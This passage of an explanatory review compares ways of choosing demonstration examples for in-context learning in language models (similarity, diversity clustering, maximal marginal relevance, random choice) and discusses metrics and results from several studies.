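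If so, the method uses a lot of computation just to get a better match. With 30 candidates for each of 1,000 test inputs, it needs 30,000 extra runs of the language model. It also needs the model's token probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide. Because the choice of examples depends on the test input, the method has the same labelling problem as the similarity rule.

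## Varied examples, random examples and when the choice matters

The diversity rule fills the prompt with examples that differ from one another. It needs only k labels, so it suits tasks where labels are scarce, provided it beats random selection.

### Choosing one example from each cluster

Margatina and colleagues embed every text in the pool with Sentence-BERT and sort the embeddings into k groups with a standard method called k-means. It starts with k provisional centres and assigns each text to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its texts, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The aim is to make this sum small:

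Σⱼ Σ ‖e(x) − μⱼ‖²

The inner sum runs over the texts x in cluster j, and μⱼ is the centre of that cluster. With k = 16, the rule takes one example from each of the 16 clusters.

Choosing one example from each cluster guards against repetition. If a large pool divides into 16 clusters of equal size, 16 random examples would, on average, come from only about ten of them, so some topics would appear several times and others not at all. The 16 examples chosen by cluster are then used for every test input.

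The method gives a cluster of five garbled texts as much room in the prompt as a cluster of five thousand ordinary ones. It also groups texts by topic and wording, so the chosen examples may not include every label.

Diversity ranked second with few exceptions, all in multiple-choice tasks with OPT models. Margatina and colleagues call its regular lead over random choice a strong signal that varied examples make good demonstrations. The lead may still be small, since their list of contributions describes diversity as only slightly better than random.

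They also cite work by Levy and colleagues on turning sentences into formal queries when the correct queries have structures that never occur in the training data. No neighbour contains the whole structure, and adding varied demonstrations helped substantially.

### Accuracy and F1

Whether similarity ranks first depends on the metric. Margatina and colleagues plotted the classification results of three GPT models by both F1 and accuracy. Diversity came first by accuracy, followed by similarity and then random choice.

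Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. F1 is calculated for each label separately. Precision is how often the model is right when it gives that label, and recall is the share of cases with that label that it finds. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The macro average is the mean of these scores over all labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Margatina and colleagues don't specify which average they used, but the macro average is common for tasks where some labels appear more often than others.

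Suppose a test set has 90 harmless comments and 10 hateful ones. One model labels every comment harmless. Another finds 7 of the 10 hateful comments but wrongly flags 12 harmless ones.

| Model | Accuracy | F1 for harmless | F1 for hateful | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls everything harmless | 90% | 0.95 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Finds 7 of 10 hateful comments | 85% | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.70 |

The model that finds nothing wins on accuracy and loses badly on F1.

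Something similar may explain the change in ranking. If a tenth of the pool is hateful, 16 random examples include no hateful comment almost one time in five, and the diversity rule doesn't guarantee one either. A fixed prompt without hateful examples could push the model towards "harmless", which lowers accuracy only a little. The similarity rule can pick several hateful examples for a hateful test comment, which should help the model predict the rare label. Margatina and colleagues don't test this explanation, but they warn that the choice of metric can mislead.

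Their conclusion that similarity wins across "all model families, sizes, and tasks" is therefore too strong. Similarity wins on F1, but diversity does better when every error counts equally, at least on these averages. Similarity still beats random choice on both metrics.

Accuracy and macro F1 sometimes agree. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, found very similar trends for both metrics on five classification datasets. They compared retrieved examples with random ones and didn't test diversity, so their result supports the finding that similar examples work better than random ones, but doesn't show whether they work better than diverse ones.

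### Combining similarity with diversity

The nearest neighbours of a test input often resemble one another as well, so a prompt made of them can be repetitive. Kapuriya, Kaushik and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Role of Diversity in Example Selection for In-Context Learning*, tried to fix this with maximal marginal relevance, a method from document search. They retrieve three times as many neighbours as they need, then choose among them one at a time. Each candidate u gets the score

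score(u) = α · sim(x, u) − (1 − α) · max sim(u, s)

where x is the test input, s ranges over the examples already chosen, and α sets the balance. At α = 1 this is the plain similarity rule.

In the earlier film-review example, the review about flat jokes is closest to the input "Two hours I will never get back", so it goes in first, and the next pick depends on α.

| Candidate | Similarity to input | Similarity to first pick | Score at α = 0.9 | Score at α = 0.5 |
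|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, but worth every minute. | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| The worst acting I have seen all year. | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.46 | −0.10 |
| I would happily see it again tomorrow. | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.14 |

With α at 0.9, the method picks the review about length second. At 0.5, it instead picks a review that has little to do with the input, only because that review is unlike the first pick.

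Kapuriya and colleagues tested the method with three models of 2.7 to 8 billion parameters on four tasks: entailment, grammaticality, sentiment and sorting questions by type. They measured similarity both by shared words and by embeddings, for 24 comparisons with plain similarity. The combined method did better in 15, the same in 2 and worse in 7, but only 6 of the gains were statistically significant.

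The largest gain was on grammaticality, where the smallest model's F1 rose from 0.33 to 0.36, which is still poor for a task with two labels. Kapuriya and colleagues tuned the number of examples for each method separately, so the result compares ten varied examples with a single similar one, and some of the gain may come from the extra nine. Most of the improvements came with at least seven examples and α at 0.5 or above. A little variety seems to help when the prompt has room for it, but the method still retrieves new examples for every input, so it needs as much labelling as the similarity rule.

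### When a rule beats random choice

The selection rules matter less when the prompt is long. In *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models*, Baek and colleagues (2024) compared several of them on 18 datasets covering translation, summarisation, reasoning and classification. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. For diversity, they grouped examples with k-means and took the one nearest each centre. They also tried using only examples that a language model rated as difficult, and ordering examples from easy to hard. They tested whether each rule significantly beat random choice in each of the 54 combinations of model and dataset.

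| Rule | Significant gains, all tasks (of 54) | Significant gains, classification only (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 5 | 3 |
| Diversity | 7 | 6 |
| Easy to hard | 3 | 2 |
| Difficult only | 3 | 2 |

At the 95% confidence threshold used, up to about three of the 54 comparisons would be significant by chance. Easy-to-hard ordering and difficult examples therefore show almost no effect beyond chance. The result for difficult examples is also indirect evidence against the 2023 prediction that larger models would benefit from uncertain examples. The exception is choosing diverse examples for classification, which led to gains in 6 of 15 cases.

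Gains that weren't statistically significant may still be real, because Baek and colleagues ran each translation and summarisation setting only three times and their test could easily have missed a small difference. But a difference that small probably isn't worth much effort. Three more elaborate selection methods didn't reliably beat random choice either. This fits the GPT-3.5 results for Unc-TTP, where random choice was almost as good as the best method.

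Selecting examples by similarity worked particularly well when Baek and colleagues used only a few examples, but the gap closed as they added more. They explain this by coverage, measured with the convex hull, which is the region inside a skin stretched tightly around the examples' embeddings. In almost every dataset, the hull of 64 examples had more than 80% of the volume of the full dataset's hull, so any reasonable selection of that size already spans most of the variety available.

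This is only part of an explanation. In a space of 64 or more dimensions, 64 points enclose no volume, so the calculation must use a simplified version of the embeddings, which may lose detail. Also, if a task has 77 possible labels, 64 examples can't show them all, however widely they are spread.

Bertsch and colleagues tested such a task, Banking-77, in which the model sorts customers' requests into 77 intents. Retrieving demonstrations by shared words beat choosing them at random by 51.5 points with one demonstration and by 4.9 points with 1,500. A single random example almost always shows the wrong intent, while 1,500 include about 19 for each intent on average. At the longest prompts they tried, using one random set for every input was never more than 5 points worse than retrieval on any dataset. In summarising conversations, retrieval sometimes did worse than random choice.

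Even retrieval's remaining lead overstates what it achieves per label, because the random prompt needs 1,500 labelled examples while retrieval draws on a training set of about 10,000. Labelling only 1,500 would save most of the annotation work and lose about 5 points.

A fixed prompt also saves computation because the model can process the demonstrations once, store the intermediate results and reuse them for every test input. With 64 demonstrations of 100 tokens each and 1,000 test inputs, a fixed prompt requires processing 6,400 demonstration tokens, while a new set for each input requires 6.4 million. The diversity rule and random choice both have this advantage.

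### Worked solutions and stronger models

All these comparisons assume that demonstrations help. In 2023, for the three GPT models that Margatina and colleagues plotted, 16 demonstrations consistently beat zero-shot prompting on average across the classification tasks. Newer models are often trained to follow instructions and solve problems step by step, and whether demonstrations help them depends on the task.

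In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that worked examples rarely helped recent models with mathematics. They gave models eight worked solutions from the training data before each question in GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school word problems, or MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems. They chose the solutions in seven ways, including nearest neighbours, random choice, a fast version of vote-k and maximal marginal relevance. For Qwen2.5 and other recent models, most results matched or fell below zero-shot prompting. The occasional gains were about 0.2 points, or roughly three questions on GSM8K.

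Older and weaker models did gain, including the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Cheng and colleagues suggest that newer models have already learnt the reasoning patterns in the examples.

Part of the benefit of examples in earlier work came from the scoring method. Common evaluation programs took the last number in the output as the answer, but models prompted without examples often put the answer in a box and then kept writing. Examples taught them the expected format. Once Cheng and colleagues scored the boxed answer instead, zero-shot prompting overtook prompting with examples on GSM8K.

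They conclude that strong models mostly ignore the examples. Replacing half the words in them with "XXX" often did little harm to performance, especially for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. But one of their own checks suggests that the examples do change many answers, about as often for the worse as for the better. On GSM8K, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 made 183 errors without examples and 182 with eight examples, and only 91 of the errors were the same.

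Demonstrations can seriously hurt the performance of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before answering. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) retrieved the problems most similar to each question, along with solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model. They tested three Qwen3 models and two smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

| Benchmark | Drop with one example | Drop with three examples |
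|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | about 6–16% | up to 35% |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 1–5% | 4–8% |

Accuracy fell for all five models on both benchmarks. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the drop to similarity, because the model treats the new problem as the old one and copies its steps. An and colleagues had suspected that nearest neighbours cause the same problem in questions about long documents.

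One of Wang and colleagues' illustrations is unconvincing. The example problem splits the digits 1 to 8 into two groups that each add up to about 18. The new problem asks for numbers made from those digits that are divisible by 22. In the model's solution, the digits in odd and even positions must each add up to 18. Wang and colleagues treat this as a mistake copied from the example, but it is correct if the number uses each digit once, because the digits total 36 and divisibility by 11 then requires the two sums to be equal. The model may still have made a mistake elsewhere.

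A small experiment better supports the copying explanation. Wang and colleagues let the model reason with the example in the prompt, then removed the example before the model answered. Accuracy was higher than with ordinary one-example prompting but lower than with no example. So the example lowers accuracy when the model answers, and probably also when it reasons beforehand.

They then built a method that has the model compare the two problems, note which strategies carry over, and solve the new problem without the old solution in view. GPT-4.1's score on AIME 2025 rose from 34% to 48% with this method. The method adds several rounds of thinking as well as an example, so the example doesn't account for all of the gain. The result still suggests that a similar problem can help if the model can't simply copy from it.

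### Tasks where newer models still gain

Worked solutions to mathematics problems may be a bad case for demonstrations, because a capable model can already identify the task without them. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, studied a setting where the task is far from obvious. They placed the names of fruits on a grid that the model never saw, and gave it a random walk across the grid, such as "lime, cherry, fig". They then gave it a few pairs of fruits as examples of a move of two steps in one direction, and the model had to make the same move from a new fruit.

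Each demonstration here is a whole solved puzzle with its own walk and fruit positions, so the model can't simply copy its answers. Matsutani and colleagues tested three Qwen3 models on five grid shapes with up to 32 demonstrations. Demonstrations raised accuracy for every combination of model and grid shape, with diminishing returns. They also report improvement across nine models from seven families, and even when the demonstrations used a different grid shape from the test puzzle.

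To find out why, Matsutani and colleagues used a simple classifier to recover the layout of the grid from the model's internal activations. It did so equally well with and without demonstrations, so the model had already inferred the layout without them. Erasing that information hurt the model's answers more when the prompt had demonstrations. The demonstrations seem to help the model use what it has already inferred, though the researchers accept that shortcuts, such as ruling out candidate answers, also contribute.

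Random demonstrations also helped models choose actions on websites, make legal moves in the board game Othello, and score higher on the ARC-AGI visual puzzles. The puzzle result is the weakest. The models solved so few puzzles outright that Matsutani and colleagues counted correct squares instead, and copying the input grid gets 51% of squares right on one version and 57% on the other.

In text classification, the gains from demonstrations can be large or negligible. Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, tested 12 open models on sorting Ukrainian news by topic and predicting the outcomes of Ukrainian court cases. Among the ten models that gave usable answers, demonstrations added an average of 23.9 points on news and 3.4 on court cases.

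Some of the news gain probably came from showing the models what form the answer should take. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model had the largest gain, rising from 6.9% to 54.4%. Guessing among the seven topics would score about 14%, so the model must have had trouble with more than the content of the articles. The legal average may be too low because Ovcharov cut each legal demonstration to 300 characters to fit the smaller models. The full texts are typically 5,000 to 30,000 characters long, so the cut may often have removed the part that explains the outcome.

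Llama 3.3, the largest model at 70 billion parameters, was the only one to lose points on both tasks, 2.5 on news and 1.0 on court cases, though neither loss was significant. When Ovcharov blocked the model's attention to the demonstrations, its news score rose from 55.9% to 59.3%, slightly above the zero-shot 58.3%. Ovcharov ran this model in a compressed form, which may have contributed to the losses.

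Small models benefit from demonstrations more regularly. In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026) tested five models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, released in 2024 and 2025, on three datasets of natural language inference. The task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another or, in one of the datasets, whether a sentence answers a question. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, the best prompt with random demonstrations had a significantly higher F1 than the zero-shot prompt. Phi-4-mini gained the most, rising from 0.41 to 0.75 on science sentences, while Gemma 2 gained less than 0.03 on each dataset.

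These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of demonstrations, because Dikaios and colleagues tried eight prompt set-ups with demonstrations for each combination and picked the best one using the same test data. The best set-up also varied a great deal, so someone who had to fix the number of examples in advance would gain less. Llama 3.1 did best with a single example on all three datasets, while Phi-4-mini gave the same answer to nearly everything on one dataset until it had more than five examples.

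With a single demonstration, the label also affected performance. An example whose second sentence follows from the first usually worked best, and the effect was significant for several models. None of the four rules in the 2023 comparison uses labels to choose examples, and none could do so with an unlabelled pool.
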